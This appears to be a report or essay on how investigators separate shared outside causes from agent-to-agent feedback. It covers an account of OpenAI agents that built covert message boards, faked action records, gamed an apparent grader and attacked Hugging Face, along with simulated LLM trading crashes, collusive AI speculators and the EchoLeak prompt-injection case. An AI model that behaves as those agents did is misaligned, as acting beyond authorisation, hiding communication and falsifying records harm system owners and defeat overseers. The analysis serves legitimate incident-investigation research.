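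The spread slowed quickly, though. The board gained 53 writers in the first three hours and 23 in the next three, while traffic fell from about 400 messages an hour to about 250. If each new writer had brought in more than one other, growth should have sped up. Perhaps most of the agents already searching Artifactory found the board early, and later growth depended on more agents getting stuck or OpenAI launching new ones.

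The attack itself gives much better evidence of contagion. METR looked at 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began. About 20% of them were taking part when 38148c made its discovery at around 04:40 on 11 July. The share started to climb steeply at about 06:00 and eventually passed 90%. New batches can't explain this, because these agents were already there and their tasks hadn't changed. The difference was that they could now find a working way into Hugging Face on the board.

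Some of the 90% may have taken part only briefly, and an AI classifier decided which agents counted as participants. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a rise of 70 percentage points.

A branching ratio wouldn't describe this spread very well. The rise corresponds to about 370 additional agents. If they all joined because of a single post, that post set off 370 events and those set off none, so the ratio is 370/371, or almost 1. If each agent instead recruited one other in a long chain, the ratio would also be 370/371. Deleting the post early would have stopped the spread in the first case, while the chain could have been broken at any link.

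A few posts seem to have been very influential. METR weighted messages by how much they changed what their readers did, and a small number accounted for a large part of the total. Some agents also directed others. An agent with a large budget, which had taken over PHASEONE10841's notes, sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work traceable to that agent.

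The agents' reasons for joining included both internal feedback and external shocks. METR had AI agents label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each.

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
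| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The two most common motives came from the unsolvable tasks and the false belief about the grader. Agents could form that belief independently because it had a public source, the ExploitGym paper, but they also passed it to each other through the board. The belief resembled the false report of the factory fire, except that nobody outside withdrew it.

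METR did not have time to check these labels carefully, and an agent's stated reasons may not be its real ones. Still, one agent gave both kinds of reason together: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI described another agent that stopped because it considered an action on Hugging Face's systems unauthorised, then went ahead after a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Its behaviour changed directly after it read the message, while its task stayed the same.

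### A wiped board and its replacements

The agents probably didn't need PHASEONE10841's first message to start communicating. METR found another board, set up by a different method, that agents had been using for about five hours by then. PHASEONE10841 didn't know about it.

OpenAI and METR seem to disagree about when the main board began. OpenAI dates the first message of this type to 16:01 on 8 July, while METR dates it to about 23:00. Both may be right, because they may have dated different events. METR reports that PHASEONE10841 had been creating test entries for seven hours before it used one to ask for help, which would put the first test entry at about 16:00.

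Agents independently started two boards in one day, which suggests that a third would have followed if someone had removed both. When each of tens of thousands of agents has a very small chance of starting a board, the number of boards roughly follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of two a day, the chance of a day without any is e⁻² ≈ 14%. Two cases are too few to estimate that average reliably, and it may well be too low, because an agent that finds an existing board has no reason to start another.

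But the earlier board never became nearly as popular, so the first message on the main board may have affected how fast communication grew, even if some board would have appeared without it.

OpenAI had already tested, by accident, whether particular messages were necessary. On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note in Artifactory asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes, and over the following weeks they built a message board. On 4 July their traffic brought Artifactory down. OpenAI rebuilt the service on 6 July. The rebuild also erased the board, which OpenAI describes as a side effect. The first agents in METR's data started at about 21:00 on 7 July. By 17:00 the next day, agents were exchanging messages again.

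The rebuild is more informative than the Moltbook shutdown, which interrupted owners and agents alike, because it removed the messages but left the unsolvable tasks, the models and a shared service in place. OpenAI had also tightened access to Artifactory, which should have made a new board less likely. A new board still appeared within about 20 hours, so no message on the old one can have been needed to trigger it. In general, if a failure soon returns after a reset, whatever the reset removed was not needed to start it.

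The reset did not remove what the models had learned. According to OpenAI, the main model had been trained while agents had a message board and unintended internet access. In some training runs, agents that improvised ways to communicate received rewards, which made the behaviour more likely. Over one run that contributed to the model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the more serious forms became much more common.

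The old boards could therefore have influenced the July agents even if none of the messages survived. This would be a slow feedback loop through training, like the one the RealPage settlement was meant to cut. The July agents' readiness to use a message board is a starting condition if the boundary includes only the agents launched from 7 July, but it would be partly a product of internal feedback if the boundary also includes the agents trained in May and June. To test whether the old boards had this influence, OpenAI would have to give the same tasks to a version of the model saved before agents began using such boards.

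Two later interruptions removed something else.

| Removed | Date | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| All messages on the old board | 6 July | Agents set up new boards on 8 July |
| Many agents, including all eleven main coordinators of the attack | 12 July | Traffic fell, but the intrusion continued |
| Access to Hugging Face | 13 July | The attack ended, while agents were again attacking OpenAI's own systems |

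After the main coordinators had gone, another agent took on a similar role on 13 July. No particular message or leader seems to have been essential. But nobody cut off all communication while keeping the tasks and models the same, so these interruptions can't show how large the attack would have been without communication.

On 19 July, agents based on a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to regain administrator access. This time nobody had cleared out the material, so the new agents didn't have to repeat the work. Agents could start again without old messages and files, but having them probably made later attacks faster.

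### Likeness and contagion among copies of one model

Researchers who study friends, colleagues or neighbours have long had trouble telling influence from similarity, because people often choose friends who resemble them. If two friends both take up climbing, one may have persuaded the other, or they may have become friends because both enjoy risks. Shalizi and Thomas (2011) proved in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* that observation alone generally can't separate these explanations if the trait behind the friendship is unrecorded.

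The argument starts with a hidden trait that affects both whom people connect with and what they do. A researcher who looks only at connected pairs has selected people with similar traits. One person's past behaviour is then evidence about that person's trait, and so about the friend's trait and later behaviour. The earlier behaviour predicts the later one even if neither person influences the other, so knowing who acted first doesn't help to separate influence from similarity.

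A small example with agents shows how large the effect can be. Suppose half of the agents have impossible tasks, and 80% of those agents look for answers elsewhere, compared with 10% of the others. The agents exchange messages in pairs where either both have impossible tasks or neither does, but the messages don't change what they do.

| First agent in the pair | Chance that the second agent looks elsewhere |
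|---|---|
| Looks elsewhere | 72% |
| Doesn't look elsewhere | 23% |

The 72% comes from (0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.1²) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1). An investigator without the task records would probably conclude that agents strongly influence their partners. With those records, the investigator could limit the comparison to agents whose tasks were impossible. The chance would then be 80% whatever the first agent did, and the apparent influence would disappear.

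OpenAI knows which task each agent had, so it can deal with that part of the problem. A further difficulty is that about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model. Copies with similar tasks and instructions are likely to have the same idea at about the same stage of their work. If some work faster than others, they will have it one after another, as if it were spreading from agent to agent. The model acquired the disposition to have that idea in training, and an investigator can see this disposition only in the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

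Agents sometimes arrived at the same kind of behavior independently. In May, during an unrelated training run, an agent that needed a missing file searched Hugging Face for it with someone else's leaked login credentials. In July, at least three agents seem to have found ways to falsify their own records before another agent published the method that spread. METR suggests this method may have spread because the agent that published it included working code and instructions.

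Similarity between agents can also strengthen contagion. METR noticed that agents immediately understood messages that seemed far too cryptic to make sense on their own, possibly because the writer and reader were copies of the same model. A message that persuades one copy will probably persuade many others. Part of the spread would then depend on the agents being both similar and connected, so dividing it between the two causes would make no sense. But copies didn't always act alike, as some agents read the board, recognised an attack and declined to join.

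### Who had read what

Records of what each agent read make the problem easier, because an agent can't copy a message it never received, directly or through another agent. METR's team used the transcripts to find which agents wrote and read particular messages, then looked at what the readers did next.

By 9 July the board was so crowded that agents had trouble finding replies. That evening, one agent created a mailbox where others could leave messages for it, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent created one. Its reasoning described the mailbox as a new convention, so METR believes this agent had the idea independently. Other mailboxes followed, and seven minutes after one of them appeared, another agent inspected it, wrote that it would use the same convention, and set up its own.

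From the times alone, a reader would infer a single chain of copying that began with the first mailbox. Using records of what the agents had read, METR could identify two probable inventions followed by a clear case of imitation. Both inventions had a common cause, the crowded board, but the agents had crowded it themselves.

An agent that read a message might have acted the same way without it, and agents with impossible tasks were more likely to find the board. The evidence that a message had an effect is stronger when an agent changed course right after reading it, as many did on 11 July, because the agent's task and training were the same before and after.

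An even better comparison would include agents that never found the board. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, but METR's collection contains only those whose transcripts mentioned the board or showed other signs of the intrusion. An investigator with a sample of the others could pick agents with equally hard tasks and similar budgets, then check how many attacked Hugging Face on their own. If hardly any did, that would be strong evidence that the messages accounted for the size of the attack.

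### Weaknesses in the records

METR's first visit showed the importance of having enough transcripts. OpenAI initially provided about 285, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These contained only about 30% of the board activity related to the attack. With a larger collection, METR traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that had produced them, and six more to a likely author.

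The transcripts had start and end times but no times for individual actions, which METR estimated from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In about 139,000 checks against known times, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. But the checks came mostly from stretches with many known times, and the worst error was about nine hours. The estimates are accurate enough to establish that the attack grew after 38148c's discovery, but not always accurate enough to show which of two agents had an idea first.

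Agents had also faked the recorded results of actions in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but more skilful fakes would be harder to find. Names on the board were also unreliable, because anyone could post under any name. On 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. Agents then began to sign important messages with cryptographic keys, but METR counted only 429 signed messages by the end of that day.

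The investigators couldn't read all the transcripts, so they left most of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol. These analyst agents made errors that the humans sometimes missed for a long time. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were studying, and METR worries that they made the attacking agents look better coordinated than they were. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, so the analyst agents may have shared some of the attackers' blind spots. METR saw no sign that the analyst agents lied, but is not confident that it would have noticed.

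OpenAI decided which dates the investigation covered, and it could remove confidential information from the published version. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says the team was asked to look only at 7–13 July. METR gives the starting date as 26 June, but almost all the transcripts it reviewed were from 7 July or later. Training was outside the investigation's scope, so only OpenAI's account supports the claim that earlier boards shaped the model through training.

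The biggest gap is that nobody outside OpenAI could rerun the main model. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. With access, an investigator could take an agent's transcript up to just before it read the post about the way into Hugging Face, then let the agent continue many times in a sealed copy of its surroundings, with the post present in only half of the runs. If the post raised participation from 20% to 90%, twenty runs of each kind would be enough to detect the difference.

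GPT-5.6 Sol was still available, and METR had at least 122 transcripts of agents running on that model using the board. Replays with the model could show how much the messages had influenced those agents. But those agents made up only about 5% of the group, and the other model might have responded differently.

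## Simulated crashes with AI traders

Researchers can rerun the same hour of a simulated market as often as they like and remove one suspected cause each time, whereas nobody outside OpenAI could rerun the attack on Hugging Face with the main model. Wang and Saxena (2026) ran such tests in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, using simulated traders that copy the decisions of three language models. Some of their crashes happened because hundreds of agents had received the same headline, and others because agents sold when the price fell, which pushed it down further.

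### How three models trade

The models were OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna (Luna), deepseek-v4-flash (DeepSeek) and Google's gemini-3.5-flash (Gemini). Each model received 108 market descriptions, three times each, and answered with an order to buy, sell or hold. The descriptions combined nine price changes over the last five minutes, from −6% to +6%, with three stocks and two positions. In both positions the model held 300 shares, either just bought or at a 3% loss. Half of the descriptions included an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts.

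Luna sold in 77% of the cases with the headline, and DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time. They nearly always sold the whole position. Without the headline, Luna never traded; DeepSeek sold after large falls if it was already losing money, doing so in 89% of cases when the price had dropped 6%; and Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just acquired its shares, but sometimes sold if it was losing money.

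Wang and Saxena turned these answers into a table of probabilities. A simulated agent looks up the recent price change and its own profit or loss in the table, then buys, sells or holds with the measured probability.

### An hour that can be repeated

The market trades one share, whose true value stays at $100. Each second, the price moves by

price change = λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + random noise

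At first λ is $0.0004 per share, so an order to sell 300 shares lowers the price by 12 cents. After a minute of wide price swings, λ can be up to five times as high, which represents the loss of liquidity seen in 2010. *Value traders* pull the price back towards $100. For every dollar the price is below $100, they buy 80 shares a second.

Each agent decides once every 240 seconds, at its own moment within that interval. A popular open-source trading agent took at least that long to decide when Wang and Saxena timed it. Ten minutes into the hour, one of three shocks arrives:

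- a fake headline about an SEC investigation, which reaches about 93% of the agents
- a program that sells 120,000 shares in ten minutes
- a larger program that sells 220,000 shares in five minutes and causes a crash like the one in 2010 (the "outside crash").

We can calculate how far each program should lower the price if there are no agents. The price falls until the value traders buy as fast as the program sells. The smaller program sells 200 shares a second, so the price should settle 200/80 = $2.50 below its true value. The larger one sells about 733 a second, which gives $9.17. The simulated falls were 2.6% and 9.2%.

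Wang and Saxena ran the hour 50 times for each setting, with paired random seeds. A seed is a number that determines the random draws, so two runs with the same seed have the same noise and the same shock. If one of them has no agents, it is a counterfactual run for the other. The table gives the deepest fall below $100, averaged across runs.

| Agents in the market | Fake headline | Sell program | Outside crash |
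|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 Luna | 9.6% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 DeepSeek | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| 400 Gemini | 9.5% | 4.6% | 10.8% |

The agents that receive the headline hold about 112,000 shares, fewer than the smaller program sells, but they sell them within four minutes instead of ten. At that rate, the calculation above gives a fall of $5.83. Most of the remaining gap to $9.60 probably comes from orders that arrive close together by chance. When liquidity is at its lowest, each order of 300 shares lowers the price by 60 cents.

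### The same headline or the same falling price

An investigator who compared only the runs with and without agents would attribute 9.4 or 9.5 points of the headline crash to the agents, depending on the model, but wouldn't learn why the agents sold.

The other two columns help explain it. Luna agents make no difference there, because they don't trade on price changes alone. In the headline crash, they sold because of a common cause: each had received the headline, and would have sold even if no other agent had existed. The market still has a feedback loop, because price swings reduce liquidity and lead to larger swings, but it doesn't run through the agents' decisions.

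DeepSeek agents can form such a loop. They receive no headline in the sell program or the outside crash, and sell because the price has fallen and they are losing money. Their sales lower the price the other agents see when they next decide. With 400 of them, the outside crash is 8.1 points deeper.

In the headline crash, however, even the DeepSeek agents were mostly responding to a common cause. Those that received the headline sold everything at their next decision, so they had nothing left to sell when the price fell. So whether a group of agents produces feedback depends on the situation as well as the model.

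Some of the 8.1 points may not be feedback. The large program lowers the price by itself, and some agents would sell in response to that fall even if they could not see the effect of one another's sales. Because the seeds are paired, an investigator could test this more precisely by showing the agents the prices from the matching run without agents, while still letting their orders move the simulated price. Any selling that remained would be a response to the outside program, and any additional selling in the original run would be feedback.

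The cause of Luna's crash is similarly uncertain. Luna's 77% is an average over rising and falling prices, yet its headline crash was as deep as DeepSeek's. Luna may have held its shares mainly after price rises, which matter little in a crash. Or a falling price may have made it more willing to act on the headline, which would be feedback. Rerunning the crash while showing the agents a fixed price would distinguish these explanations.

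The price path is a poor guide to what caused a crash. In one run where agents reacted to a headline, the price dropped to about $91 and recovered within minutes. The large sell program produced almost the same path with no agents. With 800 DeepSeek agents, the smaller program led to a fall of at least 10% in 98% of runs. A fall of about 10% could therefore come from a large seller, from many agents reacting to one headline, or from a modest seller whose effect the agents amplified.

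### What a successful safeguard says about the cause

Wang and Saxena also tested safeguards, each of which blocks a different step. With *corroboration*, agents act on a headline only if a second source confirms it. A *loss limit* stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3%. A *fast freeze* blocks all agents' new orders for ten minutes after a sudden fall, without waiting for a language model to respond.

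| Safeguard, with 400 agents | Headline, Luna | Sell program, DeepSeek | Outside crash, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Corroboration | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Loss limit | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Fast freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

Corroboration gives the clearest result because it blocks only the headline. It removes the headline crash and changes nothing else. (It would not help if the news were true. When the share's real value dropped by 8%, 400 agents pushed the price a further 9.6–11.1% below the new value.)

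The loss limit's results are harder to interpret. The limit removes the agents' effect on the outside crash, as expected if they amplify the crash by selling at a loss. But it also cuts Luna's headline crash by more than half, even though Luna doesn't sell on price alone. Once the price has dropped by 3%, the limit blocks agents that haven't yet acted on the headline. So when a safeguard works, an investigator can't conclude that it removed the original cause. The fast freeze works against all three shocks, so its success is even weaker evidence of why the agents were selling. The same problem applies to the 2010 trading pause.

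A small change in the loss limit can create a feedback loop. When Wang and Saxena had agents sell their shares at a 3% loss instead of halting, 400 of 450 shocks ended with the price down by more than half. The first forced sales pushed other agents over the limit, and their sales pushed still more agents over it.

### Timing, variety and liquidity

The results also depend on how the market and the agents work. In the next table, a crash is a fall of at least 5%. All agents are based on DeepSeek, except in the row with mixed models. The outside crash without agents is 9.2% in every row.

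| Change | Headline runs that crash, 200 agents | Headline runs that crash, 400 agents | Depth of outside crash, 400 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 100% | 17.3% |
| Each agent has its own interval, 60–600 seconds | 0% | 13% | 13.3% |
| Three models mixed | 92% | 100% | 12.8% |
| Five types of investor | 4% | 100% | 14.1% |
| Liquidity doesn't shrink | 0% | 100% | 13.4% |
| Decisions every 60 seconds | 100% | 100% | 35.9% |

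Spreading out the decisions prevents most headline crashes with 400 agents, because the value traders have more time to buy the shares. This matters because real agents don't share a schedule. But it only raises the number of agents needed to cause a crash, since 600 still crash the market in 97% of runs. It also removes only about half of the deepening in the outside crash.

Mixing the models hardly reduces the crash that follows the headline, because all three sell when they see it. It helps more in the outside crash, because a third of the agents are now Luna, which doesn't react to the price. Mixing models therefore reduces a crash only if they differ in the reaction that drives it.

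Shrinking liquidity deepens the crash only when the agents are present. If liquidity stays constant, the agents make the outside crash 4.2 points deeper. If liquidity shrinks but there are no agents, the crash is no deeper than the outside crash alone. With both, it is 8.1 points deeper. The extra 3.9 points can't be attributed to either the agents or shrinking liquidity alone, as with the nine orders in the bearings example.

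Whether Luna's trades respond to prices also depends on its instructions. Wang and Saxena added a sentence to the prompt that described the investor as one of the five types, such as a cautious retiree or a momentum trader, who follows recent price movements. With these personas, 400 Luna agents deepened the outside crash to 12.7%, and the smaller sell program caused a crash in every run rather than in none. An investigator needs to know both an agent's model and its instructions to predict whether it will amplify a fall.

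### From the simulated market to a real one

The simulated agents' decisions come from a table, and each entry rests on only nine answers. Wang and Saxena checked how much this matters by repeatedly drawing new sets of nine from those answers. The outside crash with 400 DeepSeek agents stayed between 15.8% and 18.1% in most of these tests. Gemini's results varied much more, and with 800 agents the smaller sell program crashed the market in anywhere from none to all of the runs.

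They also replaced the table with live calls to Luna for the ten minutes after the headline. The market crashed in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents, the same as with the table, and in all 5 runs with 400. This supports the headline result. But the live test didn't include DeepSeek, so the evidence for amplification still depends on the table. Unlike the table, a real agent might remember its last decision or notice that the market was behaving strangely, which could change how it responds to a fall.

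The simulated market is much simpler than a real one. It has only one stock, which every agent owns, and the value traders always know what it is worth. The number of agents needed for a crash applies to a thinly traded stock. In a market five times as deep, it took 1,500 agents to cause a crash in every headline run. That is about 1% of the more than 150,000 AI agent accounts that the US broker Robinhood had reported by September 2026. But that many accounts would have to hold the same stock and respond in the same way, and nobody has shown that they do. The simulation is more reliable as evidence that these mechanisms can cause crashes than as an estimate of how likely a crash is.

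Replaying a famous incident adds another difficulty, because the models may recognise it. In 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report falsely that explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama, and US shares briefly fell. When Wang and Saxena showed Gemini the original tweet, it sold in only 28% of cases, and most of its other answers mentioned the hack or called the tweet a hoax. When they replaced Obama's name with "the President", it sold in 96% of cases. Testing Gemini with only the original tweet would have greatly understated how likely it is to sell in response to a new hoax.

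### Speculators who build a bubble together

All three shocks in that market come from outside, so the experiment can't show how often agents destabilise a market by themselves. In an hour without a shock, 400 DeepSeek agents set off the fast freeze 0.6 times on average, and 400 Gemini agents set it off 2.4 times. But falls of well under 1% trigger the freeze, so these freezes are far from crashes.

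Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji have studied a market in which more of the instability comes from within. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes their AI speculators, which learn by Q-learning, like the pricing algorithms, and receive information about an asset's value. A more advanced version can also plan, anticipating how its trades will affect later prices. The other traders include trend followers, who buy when the price has been rising.

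The planning speculators learned to exploit trend followers. In the run that Goldstein describes, the asset's true value rises. The speculators buy heavily at the same time and push the price above the new value. Trend followers buy too, and the speculators sell to them before the price returns to the true value. The rise in value is an external shock, but the traders create the bubble. The speculators cannot communicate, and nobody has told them to manipulate the price.

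Dou (2026) points out in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* that such a scheme is hard to sustain. Once the bubble is large, each speculator can gain by selling before the others. If no large bubble forms, the others can do little to punish a speculator that doesn't take part. The algorithms nevertheless learned rules triggered by price levels, which let them coordinate. They settled on destabilising strategies when trend following was strong.

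This makes the trend followers an obvious cause to remove, which an investigator could do in two ways. The first is to take them out of a market whose speculators are already trained. The speculators would keep trying a strategy that no longer works, and the result would show how much the trend followers contributed to that particular bubble. The second is to train new speculators without trend followers. They would probably learn something else, which would show whether the strategy needed trend followers to develop. Because the speculators learn, these are different counterfactuals and may give different results.

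Similar outcomes again had different causes in a simpler version of the speculators, which reacts to past results without planning. These speculators earned profits above the competitive level both when random trading was rare and when it was very common. When it was rare, they held back because aggressive trades would trigger retaliation, which Goldstein calls "artificial intelligence". He uses "artificial stupidity" for the other case, in which a few bad experiences had taught them to avoid aggressive trades altogether.

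Goldstein argues that such experiments are quite credible as evidence about real markets because AI agents can't tell a laboratory from the field. This argument is reasonable for Q-learning, which only records which actions were rewarded, but less convincing for language models, because Gemini recognised the 2013 hoax. It also doesn't guarantee that the simulated market resembles a real one.

### Dividing a crash among the agents' actions

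The simulations so far remove one cause at a time for the whole group. In *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) instead tried to measure how much each agent's individual actions contributed to an extreme event. They used three existing simulations in which language models play people: an economy with soaring inflation, a stock market and a social network that becomes polarised.

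An extreme event occurs when a measure of risk, such as inflation, passes a set threshold. To find out what an action contributed, Tang and colleagues rerun the simulation with some actions replaced by ones that experts consider safe. They then score each action with the Shapley value, the same rule used to divide the bearings orders between the false report and the feedback.

Even four agents acting five times each take 20 actions, and keeping or replacing each action gives 2²⁰ combinations, about a million. Tang and colleagues therefore use a random sample. In tests of that size, a sample of 1,000 gave almost the same pattern as the exact values, which they could also compute.

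Adding up the scores by time step shows when the risk built up. In the economy, most of it had usually accumulated with 46–79% of the time between the start and the event remaining, depending on the model. In the stock market, 3–22% of the time remained, and in the social network, at most 2%. A small share of the agents contributed most of the risk. In the stock market, these agents used short-term strategies.

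Tang and colleagues also report that the agents that contributed most often behaved erratically. The results for the economy and the stock market support this, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.85. In the social network, the correlation ranged from −0.13 to 0.65, so the pattern may not be general.

The method has two problems when used to separate internal from external causes. The first is that it scores only agents' actions. If a false headline makes every agent sell, the method assigns all the blame to the agents. An investigator could fix this by treating the headline as one more item to remove.

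The other problem is more serious, because the method leaves out much of the feedback. When Tang and colleagues replace one action, the simulation recalculates prices and other conditions but repeats every other action unchanged, without letting the agents decide again. If they replaced the first order in the run on bearings, the other nine would still go through, although the agents placed them only because the stock count had dropped. The method would attribute only one of the ten orders to the first order, even though removing it would prevent all ten if the agents could decide again.

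The scores count an early sale's direct effect on the price, but not the effect of later sales it led other agents to make. This may partly explain why the stock market's risk seemed to appear so late. Letting the agents decide again would include that influence, but it would require many more calls to the language models, whose answers vary from run to run. The scores are still useful for finding which actions directly pushed a system over its threshold.

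### The Bank of England's warnings

Central bankers worry about both common responses and feedback, but public discussion often confuses the two. In *Agents of change* (2026), a June speech, the Bank of England's deputy governor Sarah Breeden warned that agents could amplify volatility if they respond similarly to the same triggers. *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (Constantin, 2026) calls this a feedback loop but describes agents that all respond in the same way to the same signal. That description fits the Luna agents' headline crash, which can happen without feedback between the agents.

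In November, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee considered both agents that respond to similar information and agents that interact across institutions, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that committee member Jonathan Hall has also warned of collusion among trading agents.

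These are warnings about what could happen. Breeden said that trading firms still seemed to use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, although this could change quickly. The Bank, Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements are now experimenting with simulations of their own to find out which design features lead agents to herd.

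## What investigators of agent incidents would need

Researchers can rerun a simulated crash because the simulation stores everything that happened in it. An investigator of a real incident has only the records that somebody decided to keep. Most existing proposals explain how to investigate one agent's mistake or how to find the one agent at fault. With either method, an investigator still couldn't tell whether a group of agents failed because of an outside event or because of one another, although some of the same records would help.

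### Investigating a single agent

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, borrow from aviation, where investigators trace an accident back from a pilot's error to the conditions that made the error likely. They sort the causes of an agent incident into three groups.

*System factors* are in place before anyone uses the agent. They include the agent's training data, the learning methods, the developer's standing instructions and the code that connects the model to its tools. *Contextual factors* are features of the situation, such as a vague task, a broken tool or a web page with false information. *Cognitive errors* are visible failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out the choice. The term doesn't imply that agents think like people. In the framework, system and contextual factors lead to a cognitive error, which leads to the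 harm.

Their main example is EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Public information shows that Copilot's filters missed the email, but not whether the model mistook the hidden commands for a user's request or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, an investigator would need the model's inputs, outputs and written reasoning, though the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

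Ezell and colleagues therefore recommend putting some information in every incident report and keeping more sensitive material for investigators who ask for it.

| Kind of record | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted or non-sensitive parts | Complete inputs and outputs of every component, with times and anonymised identifiers |
| System documentation | Exact version, public documents, settings such as the random seed | Training methods and data, a log of changes, and secure access to the model in severe cases |
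| Tools | Name, version and what the tool lets the agent do | Each action and response, errors, and the tool's state before, during and after use |

They suggest that companies keep complete logs for an initial period, and keep them longer if an investigation begins or the agent does risky work, such as handling money. They cite as a model Anthropic's policy at the time, which was to keep inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a violation of its rules.

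A 30-day log is too short to capture slow feedback. OpenAI's agents left their first known note for one another on 12 May 2026, and the attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July. A 30-day log saved that day would have started in mid-June, a month after the first known note.

The framework has a larger gap when the failure comes from how agents interact. Suppose each of the ten manufacturers whose agents bought up the bearings files a report of this kind. Nine of the reports would describe an agent that read the stock count correctly, followed its instruction to buy early and placed a valid order. They would list no cognitive error and only one contextual factor, low stock. All nine would be accurate, but none would mention a feedback loop, because the falling count looks like outside information to each agent.

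Much of the missing evidence would be in the logs, including when each agent read the count and what the count was. An investigator could then add the supplier's record of which order caused each drop. But Ezell and colleagues don't ask anyone to link the logs to that record, which requires two companies to use compatible identifiers and clocks. They also don't ask for the records an investigator would need for comparison, which are those of similar agents that weren't involved and of normal operation before the incident.

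### Who holds the records

Reid and colleagues start from the interactions between agents. Their framework for the Australian government has three tiers, defined by the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common. The records become harder to obtain with each tier.

| Tier | The bearings case at this tier | Who could obtain the records |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One company runs all ten purchasing agents | That company, if it logged them |
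| Federated governance | Ten companies accept the rules of a shared marketplace | Each company for its own agent, and the marketplace for whatever its rules cover |
| Open environment | Unknown agents buy through a public website | Each company for its own agent only |

At the first tier, Reid and colleagues recommend logging the whole chain of actions and messages, with a separate identity for every running copy of an agent. They also suggest recording both each message and what each agent inferred from it. In cases like the invented contact list, that would help investigators find the step at which agents began treating a guess as fact.

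At the second tier, each company's logs cover only its own systems. Reid and colleagues propose a shared identity system and a shared log that nobody can secretly alter. Each company would also sign the record of its own agents' actions. The signature would commit the company to one version of events, though it wouldn't prove that version true. The companies would have to agree to these measures before an incident, since afterwards each has a reason to withhold anything that makes its own agent look bad.

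Another of their second-tier proposals, *taint tracing*, would be especially useful for finding feedback, although they intend it for tracking malicious instructions. The system labels each piece of data with its origin and passes the label on whenever something uses the data. If the stock count carried the labels of the orders that had lowered it, an investigator could see at once that the tenth agent was reacting to nine others. The labels would not show whether the tenth agent would have behaved differently without those orders.

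Nobody can require any of this at the third tier. Commercial platforms can give their own agents identities, but no comparable body issues them to agents that people run on their own computers. A court or regulator might obtain a known company's logs, but it would first have to identify the company behind an anonymous visitor.

Reid and colleagues also describe how agents could destabilise a market. Suppose an energy retailer lowers its price slightly and thousands of consumer agents switch to it at once. The surge in demand makes the retailer raise its price, so the agents move to the next-cheapest company, which then raises its own. Reid and colleagues call this failure "destabilising dynamics" and attribute it to independent agents responding alike to the same signal, and to loops through the market.

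The first switch has a common cause, since each agent would have followed the price cut even if it had been the only customer. If the boundary includes the retailers' pricing, the later switches are internal feedback, because the agents' own demand moved the prices. The delays and automatic halts that Reid and colleagues recommend can work against both, but an investigator can't tell from an alarm based on correlated actions which cause set it off. To find out, the investigator would need the retailers' records of why they changed their prices.

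### Why one culprit is often the wrong answer

Engineers who build teams of agents have the more modest aim of finding out what went wrong when a team fails at a task. MAST, a taxonomy published by Cemri and colleagues in 2025, sorts these failures into problems with design, coordination between agents, and checking the result. About a third of the failures were in coordination, such as an agent withholding information or not asking when an instruction was unclear. MAST classifies a run as a whole, so it doesn't identify the step that caused the failure.

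Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tried to find that step automatically. They define a *decisive error* as a mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. If a run contains several, they pick the earliest. Their benchmark, Who&When, has 184 failures of agent teams, and three human experts spent about 84 hours labelling the agent and step responsible for each. The experts were unsure about 15–30% of their labels and settled the doubtful cases by discussion. The best automated methods at the time identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

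Accuracy has improved a lot since then. On the same failures, *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) identifies the right agent 72.3% of the time and the right step 52.7% of the time. Its method first maps which steps used the results of which earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps backwards and forwards before choosing one. Giving the same language model the whole log gets 62.5% for the agent and 17.9% for the step, so most of the gain on steps comes from the method rather than from a better model.

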